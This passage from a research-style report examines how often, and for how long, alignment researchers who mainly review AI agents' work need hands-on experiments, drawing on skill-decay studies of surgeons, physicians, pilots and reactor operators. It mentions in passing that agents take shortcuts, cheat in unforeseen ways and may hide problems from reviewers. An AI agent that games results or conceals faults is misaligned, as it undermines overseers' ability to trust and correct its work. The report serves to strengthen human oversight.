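| They repeatedly asked it to debug or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

Participants who asked for explanations did about as well as people without AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), which recounts the trial, reports that the lowest scores were among those who delegated to the AI. That is right only if delegation includes asking the AI to debug, because participants who repeatedly asked it to find their mistakes were the slowest and scored lower than those who let it write everything.

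These comparisons are much weaker than the main result because the groups are tiny and participants chose how to use the assistant. Those who asked good questions may have been better programmers to begin with. Still, typing alone evidently teaches little, since participants who retyped the AI's code by hand did not score noticeably differently from those who pasted it.

The trial measured how well people learn something new, not how fast they lose what they already know. It is therefore most relevant to knowledge of tools, since a researcher who returns to experiments after five months will encounter unfamiliar libraries. People without AI averaged higher quiz scores at every level of experience, including seven years or more. But participants took the quiz right after the tasks, the whole session lasted about an hour, and they did not need Trio for their jobs. Shen and Tamkin expect agents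 to impair learning more than their chat assistant did, because agents leave people less to do.

O'Hara and Higgins describe a 2008 experiment by Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch that bears more directly on the loss of an existing skill. Students looked after a simulated spacecraft's life-support system, with different amounts of automatic help in dealing with faults. Some received only a diagnosis. Others also received a recommended repair, which they either carried out themselves or approved for the system to carry out. Students who only had to approve repairs showed some sign of lost manual skill, while those who made repairs by hand did not. But with every kind of help, when the system gave wrong advice, students followed it about half the time.

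In other studies too, good work done with AI was a poor guide to what people could do alone. In a logic-puzzle experiment reported in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for people who had not asked. Again, the two groups may have differed from the start. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a randomized trial with about a thousand secondary-school students, in which an AI tutor raised scores on practice problems by 48% but lowered scores by 17% on a later exam without AI.

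AI can also help people practise if they still do the work themselves. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* reports another trial, in which 968 participants practised empathic communication while an AI evaluated and guided them. They improved by about one standard deviation on most measures, a large gain. Empathic communication is far removed from machine learning, but researchers could easily copy the arrangement. For example, a researcher could write down a diagnosis of a failed experiment before asking an AI to criticise it.

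### Criteria for hands-on work

On this evidence, an experiment should count as hands-on work if the researcher makes the main design decisions, looks for the cause of each failure before asking an AI, and finds out whether the diagnosis was right. Feedback matters because, as Bainbridge noted, people learn by seeing what their actions do. The researcher may use AI to explain an unfamiliar library or do chores such as formatting plots. To restore knowledge of tools, the experiment must also use the software the agents use.

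A laboratory cannot rely on instructions alone to keep researchers from using AI on the parts that matter. In the first of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the next, about 25% did so despite explicit warnings. These were online workers with little reason to care about learning, but a researcher with a deadline also has reasons to take a shortcut.

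Practice can be quick when training runs are as short as those in the August project, since a person could make several mistakes in a day and track down the causes.

Applied to four researchers, the criteria give these judgements:

| What the researcher does | Practice in recognising errors | Knowledge of current tools | Counts as hands-on? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directs twenty agents | Little | Of agents, but not of the software they run | No |
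| Writes code with AI help | Depends on who debugs | Good, if the AI explains | Sometimes |
| Replicates a known result unaided | Good | Good only if the result is recent | Yes |
| Debugs a failed training run | Good for diagnosis, less so for noticing | Good | Yes, but incomplete |

A researcher directing twenty agents may be busy with experiments all day, and will learn things that help in review, such as which shortcuts agents tend to take. But the agents run into the errors and fix them, so the researcher is still doing oversight, only across more projects. A lab that recorded this as hands-on time would be counting the work the researcher was supposed to get a break from.

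A researcher who writes code with AI help could belong in any row of Shen and Tamkin's table. A manager can't tell which row from the finished code or the number of experiments completed, and could learn more by picking a surprising result and asking the researcher to explain it without the assistant. Whether the month counts as hands-on work should depend on who found the bugs. If the AI did, the month should not count, even if the researcher typed every line.

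Replicating a known result gives the researcher a score to check against. If the published score is 0.7 and the researcher gets 0.5, something differs, and finding it is the right kind of practice. But a researcher who knows the target may stop looking once the numbers match, even if two mistakes have cancelled out. Reviewers rarely know the right answer in advance, so a colleague could make the exercise more realistic by choosing a recent result from the agents and withholding the score until the researcher has committed to their own.

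Debugging a failed training run exercises the ability that suffered most in Shen and Tamkin's trial. But the researcher already knows that something is wrong, whereas a reviewer has to notice it first. The Pennsylvania surgeons seem to have noticed problems less well after time away. Researchers would get better practice from examining several runs, some of them sound, without being told which had failed.

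Exercises like these can give a researcher experience of rare faults, but only those that the person setting the exercise already knows about. Bainbridge warned that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, and that practice in recognising familiar faults does not prepare people for others. The agents' tricks in the April project, for example, surprised everyone involved. A hands-on period should therefore include at least one new experiment that the researcher designs, because it can go wrong in ways nobody planned.

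## How often hands-on periods must recur

A reviewer who returns to experiments after five months may struggle because of *forgetting* or *obsolescence*. In the first case, the researcher overlooks leaked test data that they could once have identified as the cause of a suspiciously good score. In the second, the researcher remembers everything they knew, but the agents now use a training library that did not exist five months ago and cheat in ways nobody had thought of.

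Forgetting and obsolescence call for different gaps between hands-on periods. If people forget fastest at first, as Hockenberry and Helmchen expect, a team that has already accepted a gap of several months may lose little more by extending it. Obsolescence, however, keeps growing as long as the field keeps changing. Related practice also slows forgetting, which is probably how the Pennsylvania heart surgeons kept up their skills between bypasses, but only current work brings outdated skills up to date.

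*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* summarises earlier research on skill decay, which found that unused skills fade faster in cognitive tasks than in physical ones. To schedule hands-on periods, a team also needs to know how much skill people lose in a given number of weeks, and the best figures for that come from medicine.

### Surgeons returning from a break

*The Impacts of Task Repetition and Temporal Breaks in Production* (Hockenberry, Lien and Chou, 2008) studied heart surgeons in Taiwan. Its main result, as Hockenberry and Helmchen later restated it, was that patients were 11 to 14% more likely to die if their surgeon had last done a bypass 3 to 14 days earlier, and 22% more likely after a longer break, than if the surgeon had done one within the past two days.

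These are relative increases. If 2.7% of patients normally die, as in Pennsylvania, an increase of 22% means about six more deaths per 1,000 operations.

At least half of the increase came within the first two weeks. If the risk had kept rising at that pace, a 20-week break would have more than doubled the death rate. The figures for longer breaks suggest that the risk rises much more slowly after the first two weeks, but the study groups together all breaks of more than 15 days. Most of those may have lasted only three or four weeks, so the study can't show whether a five-month break is worse than a one-month break.

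Hockenberry and colleagues also found little evidence that surgeons who had operated more before a break did better after it. If this holds for research, a team cannot assume that a more intensive hands-on period will let researchers go longer before the next one.

Surgeons did not take breaks at random. A surgeon who had been ill, or who had stopped getting referrals from other doctors, might have had worse results anyway. The study also did not count other heart operations that surgeons did between bypasses, and this omission probably made breaks look less harmful than they were.

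A Californian study, *The impact of short breaks from cardiac surgery on mortality* (Huesch, 2014), found no such effect. It covered all 56,956 patients in the state who had a bypass without another heart procedure between 2003 and 2005. Patients whose surgeon had done no such operation in the previous calendar month were not significantly more likely to die, either in hospital or within 30 days. They stayed in hospital half a day longer, but this difference did not hold under stricter statistical methods.

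Measuring breaks by calendar month may have hidden some harm. Suppose a surgeon stops on 31 January and resumes on 1 March. All of the surgeon's March patients count as treated after a break, even those treated on 30 March, when the surgeon has been back at work for weeks. Another surgeon who operates on 1 February and not again until 31 March has been away for 58 days but does not count as having had a break.

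Even so, the result is a useful check on the Pennsylvania figures. An extra 0.067 percentage points of risk per day would add two points over a month and nearly double the death rate. Some of that increase should probably have been visible in California despite the crude measure. Huesch called the study small and exploratory and did not think it ruled out forgetting, but the result makes it less plausible that harm keeps accumulating at the rate seen in the first week.

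### Hospital physicians who work fewer days

The surgeons were typically away for days or weeks. Kato and colleagues (2021) instead studied how many days a year hospitalists (physicians who specialise in treating people in hospital) see patients. According to MDedge's *Fewer inpatient work hours linked with worse patient outcomes*, they examined 392,797 emergency hospital stays by Medicare patients aged 65 or over, treated by 19,170 hospitalists between 2011 and 2016. They divided the hospitalists into four groups by days worked.

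| Hospitalists, by clinical days a year | Patients who died within 30 days |
|---|---|
| Fewest days (57.6 on average) | 10.5% |
| Second group | 10.0% |
| Third group | 9.5% |
| Most days (163.3 on average) | 9.6% |

The difference between the top and bottom groups is nine deaths per 1,000 patients, which Keio University's *Study Based on US Medical Big Data Finds Higher Mortality Rates* (2021) describes as clinically significant. According to a summary by Clay Smith, more work stops helping at 130 days a year.

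The 130-day figure doesn't carry over directly to alignment teams, because Kato and colleagues judged hospitalists on the same work they were practising. A researcher who spends one sixth of a working year on experiments gets about 43 days of them, while 130 days is about half the year. Those 43 days are also fewer than the average hospitalist worked in the group with the most deaths. But the researcher practises reviewing for the other five sixths of the year, and is short of practice only in whatever part of reviewing depends on having run experiments recently.

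The study also measured something closer to the share of time spent on hands-on work than to the gap between hands-on periods. A hospitalist can reach 58 days by working a little over one day a week, or by working every weekday for about twelve weeks and then not at all. Both schedules would fall into the same group, so the figures are not evidence that short gaps are better than long ones.

Kato and colleagues compared hospitalists within the same hospital and found no difference between the groups in how ill their patients were. Differences between hospitals or patients are therefore unlikely to explain the result, but differences between the physicians might. Kato and colleagues acknowledged that less skilled physicians may choose to work part-time. Other part-time physicians may be distracted by research or administration, or know the nurses less well. They may also fall behind on treatment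 guidelines, in which case their knowledge is out of date rather than forgotten. The study could not separate these explanations.

Two other details weaken the case for a strict threshold. Hospital readmission rates were nearly the same in the top and bottom groups (15.2% and 15.3%), although one might expect weaker physicians to have more readmissions. And according to MDedge, the records left out days when a hospitalist treated only patients outside the Medicare sample, so someone with 130 recorded days may have worked considerably more.

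### Colonoscopy after AI arrived

The colonoscopy study that Communications of the ACM described is closer to the situation of alignment reviewers, because AI had taken over part of the experts' work (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*). At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks possible polyps on the doctor's screen. After that, the software turned on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, and doctors could not choose which.

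Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months or so before AI was introduced with those done on AI-free days in the three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the introduction so the doctors could get used to the software. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Before the introduction, they found at least one adenoma (a precancerous growth) in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4%. Afterwards they found one in 145 of 648, or 22.4%. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later patients. The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the true effect could be small. The fall remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

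These doctors never had a gap, since they kept doing colonoscopies without AI throughout. They did 648 in the second period, only 18% fewer than in the first, so if they became worse at it, lack of practice is unlikely to be the reason. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused when they have to decide without it. The study therefore provides little evidence about how long a gap can safely last, but it suggests that regular exposure to AI might weaken unaided work even in someone who does nearly half of their cases without it.

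Other explanations are possible. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to treat more people from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study, with and without AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, said that tired or hurried doctors could also have missed more growths. Osmani doubted that a clinician with 27 years' experience could lose real skill in three months, and thought the doctors might have changed their habits instead. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long each doctor spent inspecting the bowel, which would have helped to test whether they were rushing.

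Chance may also have played a part, since a centre that does unusually well in one period will often do less well in the next. The detection rate fell by 12.1 points at the centre where it had initially been highest, at 39.7%. Doctors also found as many advanced adenomas per colonoscopy after the introduction as before, though these were rare enough that the study could have missed a change.

In a letter with the same title as the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offered a less gloomy reading. They argued that when a tool reliably does part of a job, people practise that part less and turn their attention to others, which is dangerous only if nobody preserves the skills needed when the tool fails. They recommended scheduled periods of work with the AI switched off, and separate records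 of how well doctors perform with and without it. In a reply printed with the letter, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori called their own work "hypothesis-generating" and asked for trials to establish whether the effect is real. Sánchez's review *Augmentation or erosion?*, published in October 2026, still classed the finding as an early signal from a design open to confounding.

A follow-up from June 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting decline in how often doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. In the study, 13 Norwegian doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again.

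| Phase | Six experienced doctors | Seven inexperienced doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 28.3% | 31.9% |
| With AI | 26.7% | 39.5% |
| After AI | 27.2% | 36.3% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they were using it. Neither group performed significantly better or worse afterwards than before. Among the experienced doctors, three declined and three improved.

The two studies can be reconciled. When Budzyń and colleagues measured the Polish doctors' unaided work, those doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues, including Mori, who worked on both studies, therefore suggest that the harm may disappear once people stop using AI.

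The Norwegian result is also less precise than one might expect from 5,013 colonoscopies. For the experienced doctors, the 95% interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, which would be nearly as large as the fall in Poland. The last phase covered months of work, so its average could hide a dip in the first few days without AI. The trial had no group that never used AI, so improvement over time could have masked a loss of skill. This is a particular problem for the inexperienced doctors, whose colonoscopies in the last phase came an average of 17 months after those in the first. Some of them did fewer than 30 in the last phase.

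Okumura and colleagues followed doctors who alternated for three years between colonoscopies with and without AI. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), they report that detection did not decline and that they saw no signs of deskilling. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas kept their improved performance when working without AI. But over three years the doctors could have improved for other reasons, and the researchers advise caution.

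If the harm comes from current exposure to AI and passes soon after exposure stops, a hands-on period without AI would undo it quickly. But the benefit might be brief, because a reviewer who finishes an experiment goes straight back to using AI tools to review AI systems' work. Shortening the gap from six months to three would then do little for this problem.

### Recency rules for operators and pilots

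Regulators in nuclear power and aviation use a *recency rule*, under which a person may do a job only after a minimum amount of recent practice. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* describes the American versions.

A licensed reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts in each calendar quarter. This comes to 56 or 60 hours, a little over a tenth of full-time work. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours of shift duties under supervision before resuming licensed work. All operators also take an operating test every year and practise specified emergencies, on a simulator where necessary.

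To remain qualified, an airline pilot must have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days. That can take less than a day's work, which is far less practice than the operator needs.

The operator rule allows a gap almost twice as long as the pilot rule does. A pilot's 90 days run from the latest landings, so the limit is three months. An operator's quarter begins and ends on fixed dates, so an operator could work seven shifts in the first week of January and seven in the last week of June, and satisfy the rule for both quarters with almost 24 weeks in between. An alignment team that wants to limit the gap should count from the end of each researcher's last hands-on period, as in the pilot rule, because "one experiment per quarter" could leave someone away for nearly six months.

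Google recommends a similar interval, advising that engineers be on call at least once or twice a quarter. The intervals may be similar across three such different professions because people in all of them begin to lose competence after about three months, but it could equally be because organisations plan in quarters.

There is little sign that anyone derived the figures of seven shifts or three landings from measured skill loss. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* cites no measurement that would yield either number. It argues that such rules should aim for a stated level of unaided detection, which means someone would first have to measure how fast detection declines.

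The same paper cites a 2016 study by Haslbeck and Hoermann in which 126 randomly selected airline pilots flew a precision approach by hand. How much they had flown recently predicted their performance better than their total flying experience or the time since flight school. This supports a recency rule, but doesn't show that the right interval is 90 days rather than 45 or 180.

The pilots' rule may also require the wrong kind of practice. In simulator tests by Casner and colleagues in 2014, pilots who relied on automation kept their manual control better than the thinking skills that flying by hand requires. Three takeoffs and landings give practice in manual control but may do less for the thinking skills, which fade sooner. American regulators could not easily have checked this. A government auditor reported in 2016 that they were not well placed to determine how often airline pilots fly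 manually.

A military pilot may spend years in a desk job before requalifying to fly, an absence more like a long spell in an oversight role than a missed quarter is. A team considering gaps of a year or more could look at how much extra training an air force requires as the absence grows from one year to several. Those requirements would reflect what the air force considers prudent, but measuring how much skill pilots had lost would take test flights before retraining.

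### How fast the work changes

Reactors and airliners change slowly enough that their operators return to much the same equipment. Alignment researchers do not. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks the "time horizon" of AI systems: the length of task, measured by how long it would take a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR estimated that on its largely software-based tasks, this horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. Over a gap of *g* months, it therefore grows by a factor of

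2^(*g* / 3.6)

| Gap | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|
| 13 weeks | 1.8 times |
| 20 weeks | 2.4 times |
| 26 weeks | 3.2 times |
| 40 weeks | 5.9 times |
| 52 weeks | 10 times |

If agents can handle tasks that take one working day when a researcher stops running experiments, six months later they can handle tasks that take about three. The researcher can then delegate work they previously had to do themselves, and will have to check longer chains of decisions that no person has seen.

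The two Anthropic projects show that agents took over the survey of earlier methods and the choice of starting points between April and August 2026. By August, a researcher who last ran an experiment in April would have had an outdated idea of which steps needed human attention.

Much of what a reviewer knows does not depend on what models can do, so it stays useful even when the time horizon METR measures triples. A baseline that was unfair in January is still unfair in July, and a model trained on its own test data still gets a misleading score. Knowledge of particular tools and of the mistakes agents make goes out of date faster. An agent that can work for three days has more opportunities to go wrong than one that stops after a day, and may go wrong in subtler ways.

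Between hands-on periods, reviewers still read new results every week and will see from the reports that agents are taking on longer tasks. They are less likely to learn what the reports leave out, such as a new library that silently drops some of the training data. Reading keeps part of their knowledge current, so a hands-on period only needs to update the rest.

Researchers' reviewing skills can also become outdated while they run experiments. Over a four-week hands-on period, the time horizon grows by about a fifth, which is probably manageable. After six months on an experimental team, a returning reviewer may need to be trained again.

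A team can test whether a returning researcher has mainly forgotten things or fallen behind by giving them two flawed experiments to examine, one from before the gap, with the tools of that time, and one from last month. A researcher who misses a flaw in the old experiment that they would have caught before the gap has forgotten something and needs practice, so the gap was too long for that person. If they catch the old flaw but miss the new one, they need to work with current tools. The gap was then too long for the pace of the field, and the same gap may be fine in a year when the field changes more slowly.

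### From clinical skill to research judgement

None of these studies measured whether someone can tell a sound experiment from a flawed one. Reviewers also have more time than surgeons, so they may make up for small losses of fluency that would matter during surgery.

On the other hand, surgeons usually learn within days whether a patient has survived. A reviewer who approves a flawed result may not find out for months, or ever, and so gets little warning that their own skills are declining. The finding that thinking skills fade sooner than manual ones is also discouraging, since judging an experiment is a thinking skill.

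The medical figures make it plausible that experts perform worse after an absence, even if they have done the work for decades. They don't show how quickly research judgement declines or how many weeks away are safe. Most of the surgeons' breaks were far shorter than any gap an alignment team is likely to consider, the hospitalists' figures concern total days, and the colonoscopy studies concern exposure to AI. Nobody has measured what happens to expert judgement between the third and twelfth months of an absence, the range a team would have to choose from.

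In 2026, the pace of change is therefore a better reason to keep gaps short than forgetting is. A gap of about three months would be a reasonable starting point, provided the team treats it as a convention and checks whether it works. The time horizon would grow by a factor of 1.8 over that period, and the gap is close to what operators and pilots accept.

A team with staggered hands-on periods could measure how its reviewers' error detection changes with time away from experiments, because at any time some of them have just returned from experiments and others have been reviewing for months. The team could give them all the same reports with planted errors and plot unaided detection against the number of weeks since each person's last experiment. With six reviewers, the curve would be very noisy in the first year, but it would be the first one drawn from reviewing AI work.

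## How long each hands-on period must last

A hands-on period can be so short that the researcher learns almost nothing. In the first days back, the researcher has to regain access to the machines, install the libraries that have replaced the old ones, find the team's current code and reproduce one known result. This *start-up time* is unavoidable but does little to improve the researcher's ability to judge experiments, and if it takes a week, it fills the whole of a one-week period.

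A hands-on period of *L* weeks with a start-up time of *s* weeks leaves *L* − *s* weeks of useful time. All four schedules below give a researcher eight hands-on weeks in every 48.

| Schedule | Useful weeks if start-up takes 1 week | Useful weeks if it takes 2 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Eight periods of 1 week | 0 | 0 |
| Four periods of 2 weeks | 4 | 0 |
| Two periods of 4 weeks | 6 | 4 |
| One period of 8 weeks | 7 | 6 |

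The table makes short periods look somewhat worse than they are, because a researcher who ran an experiment five weeks ago has less to relearn than one who has been away for 40 weeks. But both have to choose a question and get a first run to work.

### How long start-up takes

A week is a plausible minimum, since even reactor operators, whose equipment rarely changes, need 40 supervised hours after missing their quota of shifts.

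Newcomers can take much longer to get started when they have to earn other people's trust. *Surgical training rotation design* (Robinson, Hopkins and colleagues, 2020) examined 344 hospital posts held by 111 junior surgeons in Wales. The posts lasted 4, 6 or 12 months, so the paper converts all counts to yearly rates.

| Length of post | Operations attended per year (median) | Operations as main surgeon per year (median) |
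|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 249 | 84 |
| 6 months | 252 | 110 |
| 12 months | 271 | 134 |

Trainees in short posts attended about as many operations as the others but led far fewer of them. A simple calculation gives a sense of the delay. Suppose a trainee leads no operations for the first *s* months of a post and then leads them at a steady rate of *R* a year. For a post of *L* months, the yearly count is:

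*R* × (1 − *s*/*L*)

With *R* = 159 and *s* = 1.89, this gives 84, 109 and 134, almost exactly the observed figures. The formula implies that a trainee loses nearly two months at the start of every post, though the real build-up must be more gradual. A formula with two adjustable numbers will often fit three data points. Only 22 of the posts lasted 12 months, and nobody assigned trainees to them at random.

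Two months is probably far too pessimistic for alignment work, because a researcher who trains a small model alone doesn't need a supervisor's permission to take charge. The figures are more relevant to a reviewer who joins another team's large project for a month and may spend that time watching others work.

### One complete experiment

Not counting start-up time, the natural minimum for a hands-on period is one complete experiment, in which the researcher sees something fail, fixes it and decides what the final result means.

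Suppose a researcher wants to make a small model flatter users less and expects its score to rise from 0.4 to 0.6. The first run scores 0.9. The researcher reads the answers and finds that the model now contradicts everyone, including users who are right. They add a test in which the user is correct, change the training data and retrain. The new score is 0.55, and they repeat the run several times to check whether the improvement could be due to chance.

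If the period had ended after the first run, the researcher would have gone back to reviewing with an apparent success, and perhaps with more faith in high scores than before. A period that is too short can therefore make someone a worse reviewer. When an experiment does work the first time, the researcher could spend the remaining days diagnosing a flawed run that a colleague has prepared.

How long this takes depends on the experiment. The two researchers who tuned methods by hand in Wen and colleagues' April project took a week, but they started with a question and a way of scoring the results. Two or three weeks after start-up seems a reasonable guess for a small experiment that starts from scratch. A team should avoid experiments with long training runs, because a researcher whose model takes three weeks to train will spend most of the period waiting.

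AI tools can shorten all of this, but the researcher may learn less. Suppose an experiment takes 20 working days without AI: five to set up, five to write the code, six to find and repair faults, and four to interpret the results. An AI that explains unfamiliar libraries and writes routine code might cut the first ten days to three. The experiment then takes 13 days, and the researcher still does all the repair and interpretation. If the AI also finds and repairs the faults, the experiment takes seven days, but the researcher misses out on debugging practice, as the AI-assisted programmers did in Shen and Tamkin's trial.

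If the minimum period is one experiment, that experiment has to meet the criteria for hands-on work. Otherwise the period will get shorter each time the agents improve, and may soon last only an afternoon.

### Two-week and four-week periods on hospital wards

At least one randomized trial has compared rotation lengths. Lucas and colleagues (2012) studied 62 supervising physicians at Cook County Hospital in Chicago, where the standard ward period was four weeks. They assigned each physician a random sequence of two-week and four-week periods and compared how the same physician did at each length.

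The length made little difference to patients. After two-week periods, 21.2% of patients returned unexpectedly within 30 days, compared with 21.5% after four-week periods. Lucas and colleagues had decided in advance to tolerate an increase to roughly 23%, and the results ruled out anything larger. However, the trial could easily have missed some harm, because only about 10% of patients would have changed physicians due to the shorter periods, and the junior doctors stayed on when the supervisor left.

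The physicians preferred shorter periods. They reported severe burnout after 16% of two-week periods and 35% of four-week periods. They knew which length they had just worked, and many had been asking for shorter periods, so the true difference in burnout may be smaller.

But trainees rated the same supervisors as worse at evaluating them after two-week periods than after four-week ones. Lucas and colleagues collected 1,180 questionnaires from junior doctors and medical students, covering clinical care, mentorship, professionalism, teaching and the ability to evaluate. The ability to evaluate contributed most to the advantage of four-week periods. These are trainees' impressions, and nobody checked whether the evaluations were less accurate. A plausible explanation is that in two weeks, a supervisor may see a trainee make a mistake but not find out whether the trainee makes it again.

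The hospital switched to two-week periods, which is defensible if evaluating trainees is a small part of a physician's job, but evaluation is most of an alignment reviewer's job. A reviewer who asks for a better baseline needs to be there when the agents return their next results, to see whether they have fixed the problem or just hidden it.

The physicians were supervising during their ward periods, so the trial is more direct evidence about the gap between hands-on periods than about the hands-on periods. It suggests that alternating two weeks of review with two weeks of experiments would be a mistake, even if the experiments fitted into two weeks. It also suggests that relieving strain takes less time than developing good judgement.

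### Military surgeons in civilian hospitals

The US armed forces have spent decades on a similar problem. Their surgeons must be ready to treat severe wounds, but in peacetime they mostly work in military hospitals, where moderate and severe injuries account for less than 1% of inpatient cases. The forces therefore send some surgeons to busy civilian trauma centres, either for a course of two or three weeks or a placement of three or four years.

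*Independent Study of Force Mix Options and Service Models* (John, Berge and colleagues, 2023) assessed both arrangements for the Department of Defense. It measured workload in units that weight each procedure by the time, skill and stress it involves. The 19 surgeons on long placements averaged 53.7 units per working day, while surgeons in military hospitals averaged 10.1. At that rate, a surgeon on a placement does as much work in 23 days as a military hospital surgeon does in a year.

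Surgeons on short courses don't get this workload, so it doesn't follow that a course of about three weeks would be enough for a year. They spend part of the time in classrooms and simulators, treat patients only under supervision and compete with the hospital's own trainees for operations. In an earlier RAND study that John and colleagues cite, surgeons often said such courses had little value because they could rarely take charge of a patient. Even on long placements, some hospitals made surgeons without specialist trauma training prove themselves for several months before letting them take emergency duty alone. These surgeons spent much of their start-up time gaining responsibility, as in Wales.

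John and colleagues conclude that the short courses do not sustain surgeons' skills, and recommend ending them for surgeons. They consider the courses suitable for medics, whose skills are narrower and easier to refresh. *Surgery and technical skill decay* (de Andres Crespo, Lykoudis and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of 46 Navy medics that supports this to some extent. The medics learned to open a blocked airway through the neck. Of those who returned after a year without practice, 14% still met the standard. In another group, which had one refresher session and returned after two years, 60% did. The groups were small, but the refresher seems to have helped with this one procedure.

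Judging experiments is more like surgery, since it consists of many loosely connected skills. A two-day refresher might teach a reviewer to check for leaked test data, but it won't teach them to notice when a result is suspiciously good for some other reason.

The military also scores surgeons' readiness by giving them points for the procedures they perform. An Army surgeon on a placement at the University of Chicago scored 22,682 in 2021, against a benchmark of 18,000 and an average of 8,603 for surgeons in military hospitals. This result covers only one surgeon and relies on self-reported procedures. The low scores elsewhere are better established. John and colleagues found that only about 10% of general surgeons in military hospitals met their target. According to the news site Task & Purpose, the Pentagon's inspector general put the share of doctors who reached their yearly target at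 9% in the Army, 25% in the Navy and 41% in the Air Force.

All these figures measure how much work surgeons did, so they can't show whether patients of surgeons on long placements were more likely to survive. Even short courses looked good on a simpler measure, the share of an annual skills checklist that people completed. Doctors at one Air Force programme, for example, completed about 75% of theirs. An alignment team that counts training runs or ticks off techniques could be misled in the same way.

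As of 2026, nobody could say how long military medical staff need to spend in civilian placements, although auditors had repeatedly asked for better evidence. GAO, which audits for the US Congress, reviewed an early trial of these placements in *Medical Readiness* (1998). Only four surgeons had finished, but GAO already doubted whether visiting surgeons would get enough experience. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of DoD Efforts to Assign Medical Personnel to Locations* (2025) recommended that the military's health agency list its civilian partnerships and assess their performance. According to GAO's *Defense Health Care* (2026), the agency still did not know how many partnerships existed, and the Defense Department had not fully assessed what they contributed to readiness.

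The long placements are also a poor template for rotation, because a surgeon who works in a trauma centre for three years and leaves only for deployments spends most of that time on hands-on work, while an alignment reviewer on the schedules above spends only one sixth of their time on it. The military evidence shows that a few weeks without responsibility do little for complex skills, but it does not show what a researcher could gain from four weeks fully in charge of a small experiment.

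A long placement does not guarantee hands-on practice. Emergency physicians at the civilian centres repeatedly told John and colleagues that they spent much of their time supervising trainees instead of treating patients. An experienced researcher on a hands-on period may also drift back into supervising, especially if junior colleagues or agents are available to do the work.

### Surgeons who return from years of research

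Surgical trainees in North America often interrupt their training to do full-time research. *A Pro-Con Debate on the Impact of Dedicated Research Years* (Feinman and Schenarts, 2022) reports an average break of 1.7 years. The trainees' return to the operating theatre gives some idea of start-up time after a very long gap.

*Impact of Research Training on Performance in General Surgery Residency* (Mikhail, Connor and Ahmed, 2022) compared yearly exam scores of trainees in Toronto who took at least two years out for research with those of trainees who did not. A written exam tested knowledge and an oral exam tested judgement. The scores of trainees who left for research stayed flat while they were away, as other trainees' scores rose. Their scores remained flat in the first year back and improved only in the second. By the final year of training, the two groups did not differ significantly.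 Oral exam scores followed the same pattern, which matters here because reviewers need judgement.

The researchers' scores stayed flat rather than falling, so they may have forgotten little and only missed two years of learning. In that case, their second year back was ordinary progress, not recovery. But they had scored higher than their peers before leaving, so finishing level with them may mean they had lost that lead. Yearly exams are also too infrequent to show whether any relearning took three months or twelve.

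Other evidence about research years is weaker. *Decay of Competence with Extended Research Absences During Residency Training* (Gawad, Allen and Fowler, 2019) found only five studies of skill loss during research leave. All five relied on the impressions of trainees or their teachers rather than objective measurements. Surveys of trainees moved to other duties during the COVID-19 pandemic have the same weakness. According to de Andres Crespo and colleagues, 64% of the trainees and 75% of the teachers initially reported a loss of technical skill. A year after normal work resumed, 46% of trainees still reported a loss, but only 21% of teachers did. Either the trainees lacked confidence in skills they had regained, or the teachers had stopped noticing the loss.

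Simulator studies measure relearning directly, and their results are more encouraging. In one that de Andres Crespo and colleagues describe, ten first-year trainees got worse at a simulated task from the fourth month without practice, but needed fewer sessions to regain their old level than they had needed to reach it originally. In another, ten junior surgeons practised a simple and a complex task, then returned for a second session after a break. If their scores before the break are set at 100, with higher scores being worse, the published percentages imply roughly this:

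| Task | Before the break | On return | End of the second session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 100 | 123 | 103 |
| Complex | 100 | 181 | 118 |

People regained most of the lost skill in one session, but they lost more on the complex task and took longer to regain it. If research skills behave similarly, a returning researcher will soon be able to run the training code again, and may feel ready well before they are good at finding subtle faults. A team should not end the hands-on period as soon as the researcher feels ready.

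Hospitals can also have trainees do some of the start-up work before they return. *Supporting Residents in Their Return to Clinical Residency* (McKinley, Phitayakorn and colleagues, 2021) reports that Massachusetts General Hospital offers trainees at least two simulation sessions in the month before they come back. All seven trainees who filled in a questionnaire said the sessions had increased their confidence and ability, though nobody tested their skill. Similarly, a reviewer could install the software and reproduce a published baseline during the last weeks of review, which might save several days of the hands-on period.

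People who have never done research need far longer. Feinman and Schenarts suggest that even a full year may be too short for a surgical trainee to become productive, because becoming efficient in research methods takes time. This is only an opinion, but it is relevant to teams that hire beginners straight into reviewing. Four weeks of experiments won't give these people a skill they never had, so their first hands-on period should probably last several months and include several experiments.

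### What sets the minimum and the maximum

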